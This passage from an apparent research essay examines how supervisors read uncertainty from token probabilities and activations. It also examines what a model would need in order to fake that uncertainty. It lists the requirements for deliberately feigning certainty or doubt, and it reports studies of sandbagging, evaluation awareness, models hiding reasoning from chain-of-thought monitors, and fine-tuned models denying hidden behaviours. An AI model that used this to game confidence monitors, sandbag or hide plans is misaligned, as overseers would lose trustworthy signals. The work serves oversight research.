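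Gemma 3 27B still represented the concept it was asked to think about even while factoring polynomials. This representation weakened only slightly as the problems got harder, although the result for the hardest ones was uncertain. Thinking about the concept had no measurable effect on the model's accuracy.

The ability also seems to come from ordinary training. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 in the finished base model, then to about 0.40 and 0.42 after post-training. No stage explicitly rewarded control over activations.

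In tests against monitors that read activations, many models could hide a concept when told not to think about it, but no model learned from feedback to reliably lower a monitor's score.

### Representing an instruction

The commenter who distinguished keeping track of a task from controlling activations was writing about this benchmark. A model told to think about bread at intensity 4 has to keep track of the topic and the requested strength, and doing so could itself raise the projection onto the bread direction. A model told not to think about bread also has to remember what to avoid. It might store "avoid bread" in a different direction from "bread", and then the projection would fall even though the model still held that information.

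The benchmark's researchers replied that this is within the spirit of what they want to measure. They see little difference between representing the instruction and controlling the activations if the activations change in the requested way under one instruction and not under the opposite one. They accept that telling the two apart would probably take more fine-grained tasks.

The reply is fair if control means behaviour that follows an instruction and reverses with it. But it doesn't settle whether models can control their logits. Representing the instruction "make A and B equally likely" doesn't make them equally likely unless later layers turn it into the right final vector. GPT-4o failed to draw from distributions it could describe, which shows that representing a target doesn't guarantee producing it.

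### Why a hidden score is harder

When the prompt contains the word "bread", the model's usual processing of that word already produces activations close to the direction that the researchers measure. Attention heads can copy this information to later tokens, and Lindsey suggests that an instruction to think about the word may mark it as worth attending to. He suspects this mechanism developed for following instructions to talk about a topic.

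A hidden score gives the model much less information. The model has to use one number per turn to discover which of thousands of directions matters. It also has to vary its activations enough to learn which changes help, even though it processes the same sentence every time. And it has to connect each score with activations from an earlier turn.

Ji-An and colleagues' finding that the moral direction was easier to control than most principal components fits this explanation. Explaining to the model how a score works doesn't necessarily make the score as easy to control as a named concept. Baldelli and colleagues gave such explanations in half of their sessions, and the effect in the two Qwen models did not change. They described most of their scores in terms such as "a fixed direction" among certain principal components, which define the score but give the model no familiar concept to activate.

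Models also rank differently on the two kinds of test. Six models were in both the benchmark and the fixed-sentence experiment. Of these, only Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B showed control over hidden scores, and they came 21st and 23rd out of 25 in the benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B came third in the benchmark but showed no control over hidden scores. With so few models and such small effects, the difference in rankings may be chance, but success at one test is not a reliable sign of success at the other.

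Some models can raise or lower their entropy when asked, along an activation direction that researchers can also steer. This may be possible because uncertainty is an everyday concept that a prompt can name and the model can activate. There is no comparable concept for a logit gap of 0.85 nats.

### Whether the change reaches the last layer

In several models, the measured effect faded before the final vector. Ji-An and colleagues found that control effects built up through the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the last layer. They suggest that the last layer actively erases the signal. However, they measured the last layer along a direction taken from an earlier one, so the information may instead have changed form, possibly into a prediction of the next token.

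Lindsey found that the representation of the word fell back to its normal level by the final layer in Opus 4.1, but stayed above that level in the Claude 3 models. He compares this remaining activity to an impulse to say the word. He suggests that newer models may simply be more confident about the next token of the sentence, so that its representation overwhelms the others.

Even a representation that persists to the final layer might barely change the output probabilities. Suppose a model is copying a sentence about a bus, and an instruction to think about bread raises the logit for "bread" from 20 nats below the leading token's to 10 nats below. Despite this large increase, the probability of "bread" would still be less than 0.005 percent. Ji-An and colleagues list logits among the things future neurofeedback studies should measure.

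## What token probabilities tell a supervisor when nobody is faking

A model's token probabilities are an unreliable guide to whether its answers are right, even when the model does nothing to distort them. On short factual questions, they can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On code, and on mathematics problems that a model answers without showing its working, they often do little better than chance. Models that aren't faking also give confident wrong answers, so such an answer is weak evidence of faking.

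### What supervisors compute

The simplest measure is the probability of the answer the model gave. Longer answers tend to get lower scores, even if the model is just as likely to be right, because each extra token multiplies the score by another probability.

Mean token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. A supervisor computes the entropy Hₜ at each of the T positions in a response and averages:

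H_mean = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length, but it can hide uncertainty at the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence, splits its probability evenly between two names at one position, and is certain of every other token. The entropy at the name is 0.69 nats, but the mean over the sentence is only 0.035.

These two measures count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers according to meaning. The supervisor samples several answers, puts those that mean the same thing in one group, and computes

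H_sem = −Σ_c q_c ln q_c

where q_c is the share of answers in group c. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds a further group for outputs that express none of the expected answers.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate the problem with the capital of France. Here is a version with invented probabilities, in which the first token settles the rest of the answer:

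| First token | Full answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Paris | 0.40 |
| It | It's Paris | 0.30 |
| The | The capital of France is Paris | 0.25 |
| Lyon | Lyon | 0.05 |

The entropy of the first token is 1.22 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. Most of this uncertainty is about wording, because three of the answers mean the same thing. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and a semantic entropy of only 0.20 nats. The model would name Paris 95 percent of the time, although the exact answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.40.

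Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. For open questions, semantic entropy requires several full responses and a reliable way to tell which ones agree.

### How well the measures work

Researchers often score these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 16 measures on models that answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval) without reasoning first.

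| Model and task | Answer probability | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, trivia | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.676 | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trivia | 0.618 | 0.581 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.610 | 0.433 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.473 | 0.376 | 0.459 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 0.621 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
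| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 0.561 | 0.552 | 0.531 |

No measure is best throughout. Semantic entropy was much better than the token measures for Llama-3.2-1B on trivia and clearly worse for Qwen3-4B. The mathematics results are mostly near chance. Mean token entropy was below chance for the Qwen models, meaning that their wrong answers tended to look more certain than their right ones. These estimates are noisy because the models got well over 90 percent of the problems wrong when they couldn't write out their working, which left few right answers to compare.

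Probabilities can also rank answers well without being accurate. For Qwen3-4B on trivia, the answer probability had the highest AUROC in the table but differed from the model's accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average.

Another score, usually called P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. It did slightly better than the answer probability for Qwen3-4B on trivia, at 0.858, but was close to chance for Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.523.

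Token entropy also appears to be a weak predictor of whether code works. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between mean token entropy and passing the tests in HumanEval was −0.416 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.234 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and −0.216 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Programs with higher entropy failed more often, but entropy accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in the Llama model's results and 5 percent in the other two. An average over a whole program can easily miss a single wrong token that breaks it.

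Their strongest measure had correlations of 0.842, 0.782 and 0.303. They call it P(True) too, but it is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests. Anyone who can compute this already has a way to check the code, so these correlations are not evidence that the model's probabilities reveal mistakes.

Rakasi and colleagues also tried acting on uncertainty. A program estimated semantic entropy from the model's activations and made the model rewrite its code when the estimate was too high. On HumanEval, this lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points for all three models. The test set had only 31 problems, so each model lost one to three problems. On a second benchmark with 155 tasks, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points for two models and rose by 6 for the weakest. Rewriting until the code passed the tests always helped, as expected, since the same tests determined the score.

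Token-level measures may work especially poorly on small models. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested seven pairs of small and larger models on five benchmarks. In 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and benchmark, the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits (0.007 nats), whether its answers were right or wrong. The seven pairs include only four different small models, so many of these combinations repeat a model.

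In Mudgal's main example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D to a question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of zero. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). Mudgal concludes that the model was certain of its tokens but not of its answer.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Mudgal reports that every token in such short responses had a probability above 0.999. If the model gave D that probability, five samples would all be D more than 99 percent of the time. The entropy calculation may therefore have missed the position where the answers diverged, or used different probabilities than the sampler did.

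Mudgal also sent questions with high semantic entropy to the larger model. With SmolLM2-360M and Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 15 to 65 percent. Much of this gain could come from letting a better model answer more questions. Sending it the same number of randomly chosen questions would show how much selecting by entropy contributed. The estimates are also rough because each combination had only 20 to 50 questions.

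### Reasoning models and missing probabilities

A chain of thought can leave the answer token nearly certain, so researchers look for uncertainty earlier in the text. Bigelow and colleagues found single tokens in GPT-3.5's responses that moved the model from low to high confidence in a final answer.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes how this uncertainty changes over a chain of thought, using features such as how steeply it falls. In five models on school mathematics and logic problems, these features predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly in chains that led to correct answers. The first few hundred tokens were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.801. This could mean that mistakes show early, or just that hard problems look uncertain from the start.

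*TrAC* (2026) combines token uncertainty along one finished chain of thought with a second check, in which the model answers again from the same chain. Across five benchmarks and three model families, this worked better than sampling eight separate chains and measuring how often their answers agreed. The comparison somewhat favours TrAC, because it is trained on answers labelled right or wrong and the agreement measure is not.

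Outside researchers can run these tests on open models, but often not on commercial reasoning models. Developers usually request token probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says the expected error for the GPT-5 series is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another user, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says this restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

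There are exceptions. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer got logprobs from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but the logprobs list was empty when the output had to follow a fixed data format. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the top 20 logprobs works on GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason. Google's interface rejected a similar request for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Get logprobs at output token level*. These are users' reports, and access may have changed since.

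The companies that run the models can record every logit, so the restriction mostly affects outside auditors and customers. It is probably also one reason so many published logit readings come from GPT-4o and small open models.

### Confidence the model has not earned

Grouping answers by meaning removes uncertainty about wording, but it can't correct a distribution that training has made too narrow. Nakkiran and colleagues tested for this narrowing by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right, for example, on 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence.

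In a study with more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those below 1 billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version after direct preference optimization.

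The researchers base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a base model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every phrasing of its favoured answer. Training should produce this easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Rewarding good responses creates no comparable pressure.

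Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition that a model can predict its likely answers in advance. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own distributions of answers. Calibration was better where the add-ons learned this easily. This suggests that some information about a model's likely answers is available before it generates the first token, even in models that can't report it when asked.

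Reasoning made the models less well calibrated, sometimes underconfident and sometimes overconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but many individual chains of reasoning went wrong. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one. The same measured confidence can therefore mean very different accuracy for different models and tasks.

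*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a different standard that doesn't require right answers. It compares a model's entropy per token on its own text with its average loss on human text. If the entropy is lower than the loss, the model is more certain than its predictions of human text justify. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

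The base models' entropy per token, by contrast, rose as they wrote more, while their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulated errors, since a model has to continue from its own mistakes. High entropy late in a long response may therefore reflect drift in the text more than uncertainty about the question.

A supervisor with labelled examples can correct some overconfidence by fitting a temperature, as Kumaran and colleagues did before comparing confidence with decisions to decline. But this mostly keeps the ranking of answers by confidence, so it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It also can't help when a model makes the same error every time. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma3-1B kept giving the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and the questions never went to the larger model.

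### Reading uncertainty from activations

Activations may show how settled an answer is before the model writes it. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2 3B Instruct with ten multiple-choice mathematics problems. At each token of a response, they sampled alternative continuations and recorded the final answers. This gave an outcome distribution, the probability of each final answer given the text so far. Sampling takes millions of tokens for a single response, so they trained linear probes to predict the distribution at each token from that token's activations alone.

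They scored the probes by KL divergence, where lower is better. Probes on Llama's own activations scored 0.11, and probes on the activations of Gemma-2 2B, which read the same text, scored 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer with certainty scored 0.85, and a uniform guess scored 1.53. Another model could therefore get most of the predictive information from the text, but Llama's activations seemed to add something.

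This last difference is suggestive at best. Gemma is a smaller and quite different model, so it may represent the text less well. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens, and neighbouring tokens in one response often have similar outcome distributions, so success on these tokens doesn't show that a probe would work on a new question.

Zur and colleagues also tried steering the model towards a chosen answer. In one problem about the profit or loss on a book, the correct answer was a 3 percent profit, but the model answered a 3 percent loss. Adding a vector for the correct answer often worked until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it almost never did. Across the tokens of that response, steering success correlated with the probability of the correct answer (0.57). The model was easier to redirect while that answer was likely, though the word "loss" in the text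 could by itself explain the sudden drop in steering success.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) later extended the approach to other kinds of outcome. It reports that linear probes, applied after each sentence of a chain of thought, predicted the probability of later behaviour much better than simple baselines did, though not exactly. But probes do not always improve on token probabilities. In the programming study, the outputs of probes trained to predict semantic entropy correlated with passing the tests at −0.196, −0.475 and −0.416. These probes did better than mean token entropy for the Qwen and DeepSeek models and worse for Llama.

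Activations might also show why a model is uncertain. A next-token distribution looks the same whether the question has no single answer or the model lacks the information to answer it, as the forum post *Uncertainty without qualification* points out. A supervisor would want to clarify the question in the first case and look up the fact in the second. *U-Space* (2026) describes a method that reads separate scores for kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and incompleteness, from the activations at each token. Steering along the ambiguity direction during reasoning made the model less confident about the targeted passage.

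## What it would take to fake token-level uncertainty

A model can mislead a supervisor by accident just by being badly calibrated. To do it on purpose through its token probabilities, it would have to meet five requirements:

1. Know that someone reads the probabilities, and at which tokens.
2. Know how confident it would look without any distortion.
3. Move the displayed probability without losing the answer it wants to give.
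4. Vary the displayed probability across questions as real confidence varies.
5. Keep the plan out of its written reasoning.

In a direct test, researchers would tell a model that a supervisor reads the probability of its answer and give it a reason to look sure or unsure. They would then check whether the logits move, and whether they move the other way when the reason is reversed. No experiment published up to autumn 2026 seems to do this, so the evidence on each requirement comes from studies with other aims.

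The difficulty depends on whether the model is feigning certainty or doubt. It might put a probability of 0.99 on a guess to get a wrong answer past a check, or 0.70 on an answer it nearly always gets right, to hide an ability.

### Knowing who reads the probabilities

A network computes the same logits whether or not a program stores them, so text in the prompt or training data is the only way a model can learn that someone reads them. Papers and forum threads discuss reading logits at length, so large models have probably seen the practice described. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model applies this general knowledge to its own situation.

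There is more research on whether models recognise that they are taking a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from evaluations. In every model tested, activations from at least one layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. The separation was already present in base models and became much clearer after supervised fine-tuning. A probe can pick up differences in topic and style, though, so this doesn't show that the models use the distinction.

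Telling GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, about a monitor of its chain of thought can make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately, according to a finding from OpenAI's tests quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. A prompt that mentioned a monitor of its logits might affect the logits too, but this is a guess, because models don't routinely set probabilities the way they shorten text.

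The model would also need to know which measure of uncertainty the supervisor uses. One supervisor might use the probability of the final answer, another the mean entropy of the whole response, and a third the semantic entropy of answers from several runs. A supervisor can make faking harder by not disclosing the measure or by using several. This matters less for feigned certainty, because a model that is nearly certain at every token and gives the same answer every time looks certain on all three measures.

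### Knowing the undistorted confidence

Models have some internal signal of whether they are likely to be right, and it affects whether they decline to answer. Kumaran and colleagues showed this only for single-token answers and left open whether the same signal guides a model through a long chain of thought.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that models can act on a written statement of doubt, but that the estimates they write themselves rarely reflect their own errors. The researchers inserted estimates into models' reasoning of how likely it was to be on track, and told the models to re-examine their steps when the estimate fell below 50 percent. Phi-4 corrected itself in 38.5 percent of cases after a low estimate and in 3.5 percent after a high one.

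Models do better at judging a finished answer they gave under pressure to deceive. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave three open models scenarios with conflicting incentives, such as commercial pressure to hide a fact. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct (its belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its commitment). Another model read each answer and its reasoning, and flagged the deceptive answers.

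When it had not been told to give false answers, Qwen3-32B rated its belief in deceptive answers much lower than its belief in others. Low belief identified the deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.716 and 0.825 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The models still gave deceptive answers lower ratings when they judged the same answers in a new conversation, without the prompt that had produced them. These ratings are reports about an answer the model can see, and may not match anything it computed while writing that answer.

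This coarse knowledge is enough to feign certainty, since the model only has to identify the answer it is trying to get the supervisor to accept. To feign a chosen level of doubt by adjusting an existing preference, the model also needs a good estimate of the starting logit gap, and there is little evidence that models have such an estimate.

### Moving the probability and keeping the answer

*Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* showed that some open models can raise or lower their output entropy when told to. Most miss exact targets badly, though fine-tuning can teach them to come close.

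Newer open models still often fail to match the probabilities they are told to use. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested nine stated probabilities at several temperatures, and at every temperature each open model's choices differed significantly from the instructions for at least five of the nine. Nemotron chose the action named in the prompt in 56 percent of its immediate answers even when the prompt gave that action a probability of 1 percent. When models could see their earlier choices, five of them came close to a requested 50/50 split, but they did it by switching on 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, compared with about 50 percent for a fair coin.

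Asad and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to asking a deceptive model to look more confident. In one condition, they told the models to give a factually incorrect answer that appeared honest. In another, they also told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify. The next table shows the results for 100 ethical dilemmas with two options. Commitment is the model's own rating from 0 to 1, averaged over the deceptive answers, and token probability is averaged over all the tokens in a response.

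| Model | Commitment, appear honest | Commitment, maximum confidence | Token probability, appear honest | Token probability, maximum confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.438 | 0.850 | 0.648 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.458 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.444 | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.643 |

The instruction raised stated commitment a lot but barely changed token probability. On two other benchmarks, commitment rose by 0.14 to 0.32, while mean token probability changed by −0.004 to +0.017.

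This result shows that a model can sound much surer without its token probabilities rising. The models didn't fail to follow an instruction, though, because the prompt asked for higher reported confidence and didn't mention token probabilities. The average token probability also covers the reasoning and ratings as well as the answer. Qwen's responses averaged 473 tokens under the stronger instruction, so raising the probability of one answer token from 0.60 to 0.99 would lift the average by less than 0.001.

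Nothing in the architecture prevents a model's displayed uncertainty from changing while its answer stays the same. Entropy neurons can flatten a distribution without changing which token ranks first. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) showed that outsiders can also produce this effect by fine-tuning a model, though in that case the outsiders choose the distortion rather than the model.

Language models seem to need less specialised machinery to express certainty than to express doubt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) traced which internal features push a model towards expressing each. Features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to the logit of the certainty token, while a small group of features specific to uncertainty supplied most of the push towards the doubt token. When that group is not active enough, the model expresses certainty by default. The study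 concerns stated confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about the probability of an answer.

Post-training also pushes answers toward certainty. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 small base models with their instruction-tuned versions on choosing a whole number from 1 to 30. Every tuned version was further from uniform than its base model, by 0.115 to 0.831 in total variation distance. The largest change was in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which went from 0.135 to 0.966. The maximum is 0.967, so the tuned model gives almost all the probability to a single number.

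### What each fake costs

If a model's answer is a single token sampled at temperature 1, the displayed probabilities determine how often the model gives each answer. A model that shows 0.70 for its preferred answer will give a different one about 30% of the time. Whether faking uncertainty makes the model give its preferred answer less often therefore depends on how the supervisor or the user picks the token.

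Take questions with two options. Let a be how often the model's preferred option is right, and d the probability it displays for that option. Greedy decoding always takes the preferred option, so accuracy is a whatever the display, as long as d is above 0.5. With sampling at temperature 1, the model gives its preferred option with probability d and the other one with probability 1 − d, so

sampled accuracy = d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − a)

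Suppose a model answers two-choice questions, and its top answer is right 95 percent of the time but has a displayed probability of only 0.70. Greedy decoding keeps accuracy at 95 percent, while sampling lowers it to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68 percent. If the top answer is instead right only 60 percent of the time and has a displayed probability of 0.99, sampling gives an accuracy of 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4, or 59.8 percent, almost the same as the 60 percent from greedy decoding.

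An honest model also loses some accuracy when a program samples from its distribution, so the fair comparison is with a display that matches the true accuracy:

| Case | True accuracy of preferred option (percent) | Displayed probability | Greedy accuracy (percent) | Sampled, honest display (percent) | Sampled, fake display (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feigned doubt | 95 | 0.70 | 95 | 90.5 | 68 |
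| Feigned certainty | 60 | 0.99 | 60 | 52 | 59.8 |

Feigning doubt lowers sampled accuracy by 22.5 percentage points. Feigning certainty raises it by almost 8 points, because the model would otherwise fail to pick its slightly better option 40 percent of the time.

Displaying doubt lowers the success rate more when a task needs several right answers in a row. If a task has ten independent steps that must all be right, the model in the first case succeeds 60 percent of the time with greedy decoding. With sampling, it succeeds 37 percent of the time if it shows its real uncertainty and 2 percent if it shows fake uncertainty.

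A model also needs more precise control to produce a probability of about 0.70 than one of at least 0.99. Any logit gap of 4.6 nats or more gives at least 0.99, but for 0.70 the gap can be too large or too small.

Reinforcement learning would also work against feigned doubt, since it tends to concentrate probability on the answer that scores best.

All this suggests that feigning certainty is easy and close to what post-trained models do by default. Feigning a chosen level of doubt seems hard under any decoding method, and under sampling it also makes the model sometimes output tokens it would otherwise avoid. Both conclusions are inferences from arithmetic and from experiments on models that had no reason to mislead anyone. Nobody has measured how hard either kind of feigning is, or how much it harms the output, in a model that was trying to deceive its supervisor.

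The inference has two limits. Doubt lowers accuracy less at lower sampling temperatures, and not at all under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, the sampled accuracy in the first case rises from 68 to 77 percent. The calculation also assumes that the two options are different answers, not two wordings of the same one.

A supervisor who watches only for signs of uncertainty will miss feigned certainty. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that monitors comparing each token's log-probability with the model's own entropy can't react to a token the model is confident about, whether it is right or badly wrong. In a test on simulated token streams, such a monitor raised an alarm on 63 percent of healthy streams but only 42 percent of those stuck in a confident loop.

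### Varying the display across questions

A model that displayed 0.70 on everything would be easy to spot, because real confidence varies. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows roughly how it varies. The researchers scored responses from five models with four measures of token certainty, including the logit gap. They tested whether each score indicates which questions the model tends to get right, and whether it indicates which of several responses to the same question are right.

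For all five models, every measure did better across questions than within a question. Within a question, two of the measures were near or below chance for both Qwen models and for Gemma4-26B. So natural certainty is a better indicator of which questions are hard for a model than of which of its responses are correct.

To feign doubt convincingly, a model would have to reproduce this pattern at lower confidence. It would need to look somewhat unsure on questions it finds easy and more unsure on questions it finds hard, which requires both a graded estimate of its own confidence and graded control of its output probabilities. Feigning certainty requires much less imitation. Many small post-trained models already assign a probability close to 1 to every token they produce, right or wrong, so a constant probability near 0.99 would look ordinary in them.

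Small models told to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, adjust their answers poorly to the content of the questions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions and told them to do badly. A model that avoided the right answer on each question would score below chance. Llama-3-8B instead shifted toward fixed positions in the list, choosing E 31.8 percent of the time and F 26.1 percent. The entropy of its answer positions fell from 0.977 to 0.793 of the maximum. Phi-3.5-mini chose its favourite position, J, more often than before, while Qwen-2.5-7B didn't comply.

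A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the answer options. Llama-3-8B still favoured the same positions, and its accuracy rose to 72 percent when the right answer was in the position it favoured most. The model apparently chose answers by position, with little regard for their content. If models of this size can't tailor wrong answers to the question, they probably can't tailor probabilities either. But the researchers expect that larger models may learn strategies that respond to content.

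### Keeping the plan out of the reasoning

For most of 2026, the best reason to expect that a written plan would be visible in a model's reasoning was that models had little control over that reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. Thirteen models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance slightly. According to the conference version, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 percent of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome".

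Astra has weakened this argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's monitors. Forkast, a trade news site, reports control over the reasoning of 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, measured at equal lengths.

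These findings come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly apply to tasks that need little reasoning. Faking the probability of a single answer might be such a task, since the model could in principle do it in one forward pass with no written plan. It therefore matters how well models can control their outputs without writing anything first.

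The evidence here is more reassuring, because the most precise control seen so far tends to rely on text. In March 2026, *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* found that some frontier models can act at low rates specified in their instructions, mostly through visible reasoning. This result is about behaviour across runs, not logits.

A different architecture could change this. Forkast also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it repeats part of its internal computation before producing a token. If so, the network has more steps in which to estimate and correct its starting preference before it outputs anything. Neither Forkast nor OpenAI describes a test of whether Astra can set its probabilities this way.

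### Checking with known answers

A supervisor can test the display on questions with known answers by recording the displayed probability for each question and counting how often the model's preferred option is right.

Both worked cases fail this check within 20 questions. A displayed probability of 0.70 predicts about 14 right answers, but the model that is right 95 percent of the time will typically get 19. A model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would get 19 or more right less than 1 percent of the time. A displayed probability of 0.99 predicts at most one mistake, but the model that is right 60 percent of the time will typically make eight.

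The check can show a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, but not its cause. Post-trained models are often overconfident, so eight mistakes at 0.99 probability would look like ordinary overconfidence. Feigned doubt would attract more attention, because models that answer immediately are rarely far more accurate than their probabilities suggest. However, models can be underconfident without faking it, for example when they reason through easy mathematics problems.

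If the model shrank all its logit gaps in the same proportion, a supervisor who has measured the mismatch between its probabilities and its accuracy can correct it by fitting a temperature. If the model assigns 0.99 to every answer, no correction will show which answers are more likely to be correct, but the supervisor at least learns that the probabilities are uninformative.

Selective faking is harder to catch. Suppose the model feigns certainty on one question in a hundred, showing a probability of 0.99 where 0.60 would be honest. This raises the average probability it shows by about 0.004. On a thousand known-answer questions, the measured accuracy would be uncertain by more than a percentage point, so comparing it with the average probability would not reveal the faking. The supervisor would need many known-answer questions of the kind the model fakes.

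The check fails outright if the model can tell tests from real use and gives honest probabilities only on the tests. Questions with known answers often come from benchmarks or resemble them, so they are relatively easy to recognise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A model might recognise a test and say nothing, so a chain of thought that never mentions testing doesn't rule this failure out.

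*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results on how often models act on recognising that they are being tested. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about testing in a chain of thought changed how often models took covert actions. In another, such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests. These results concern actions and answers, and none shows a model changing its probabilities because it recognised a test.

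Supervisors can make the check harder to recognise by using ordinary requests whose answers become known later. For example, they can compare a programming assistant's confidence in a fix with whether the fix passed the user's tests the next day. This doesn't help when nobody can establish the right answer, which is when a supervisor would most like to rely on the model's confidence.

Activations offer another way to check for faking. According to the forum post *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, 14 open models could not use their control over activations to evade a deception probe while sandbagging.

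### What failure under prompting leaves open

Most of the evidence against deliberate faking comes from models failing to do something when prompted. These failures don't prove inability, because a different prompt might work, or a little training might, as it did in the fine-tuning study by Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues. Developers are unlikely to deliberately train a model to feign doubt. But if they rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that reads logits, training would shape the logits directly, and the result could look like faking whether or not the model represented any plan to fake.

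*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how much can change between prompting and training. It compares four lie detectors. One asks a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and uses the probabilities of its answers to classify the suspected lie. Two others read activations, and the fourth is a language model that reads the chain of thought.

They first tested the detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie. Then they fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions with hidden behaviours that the models denied when asked. One version treated the user as female. It chose the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, after reasoning that the user was a woman. When asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender, then denied knowing it.

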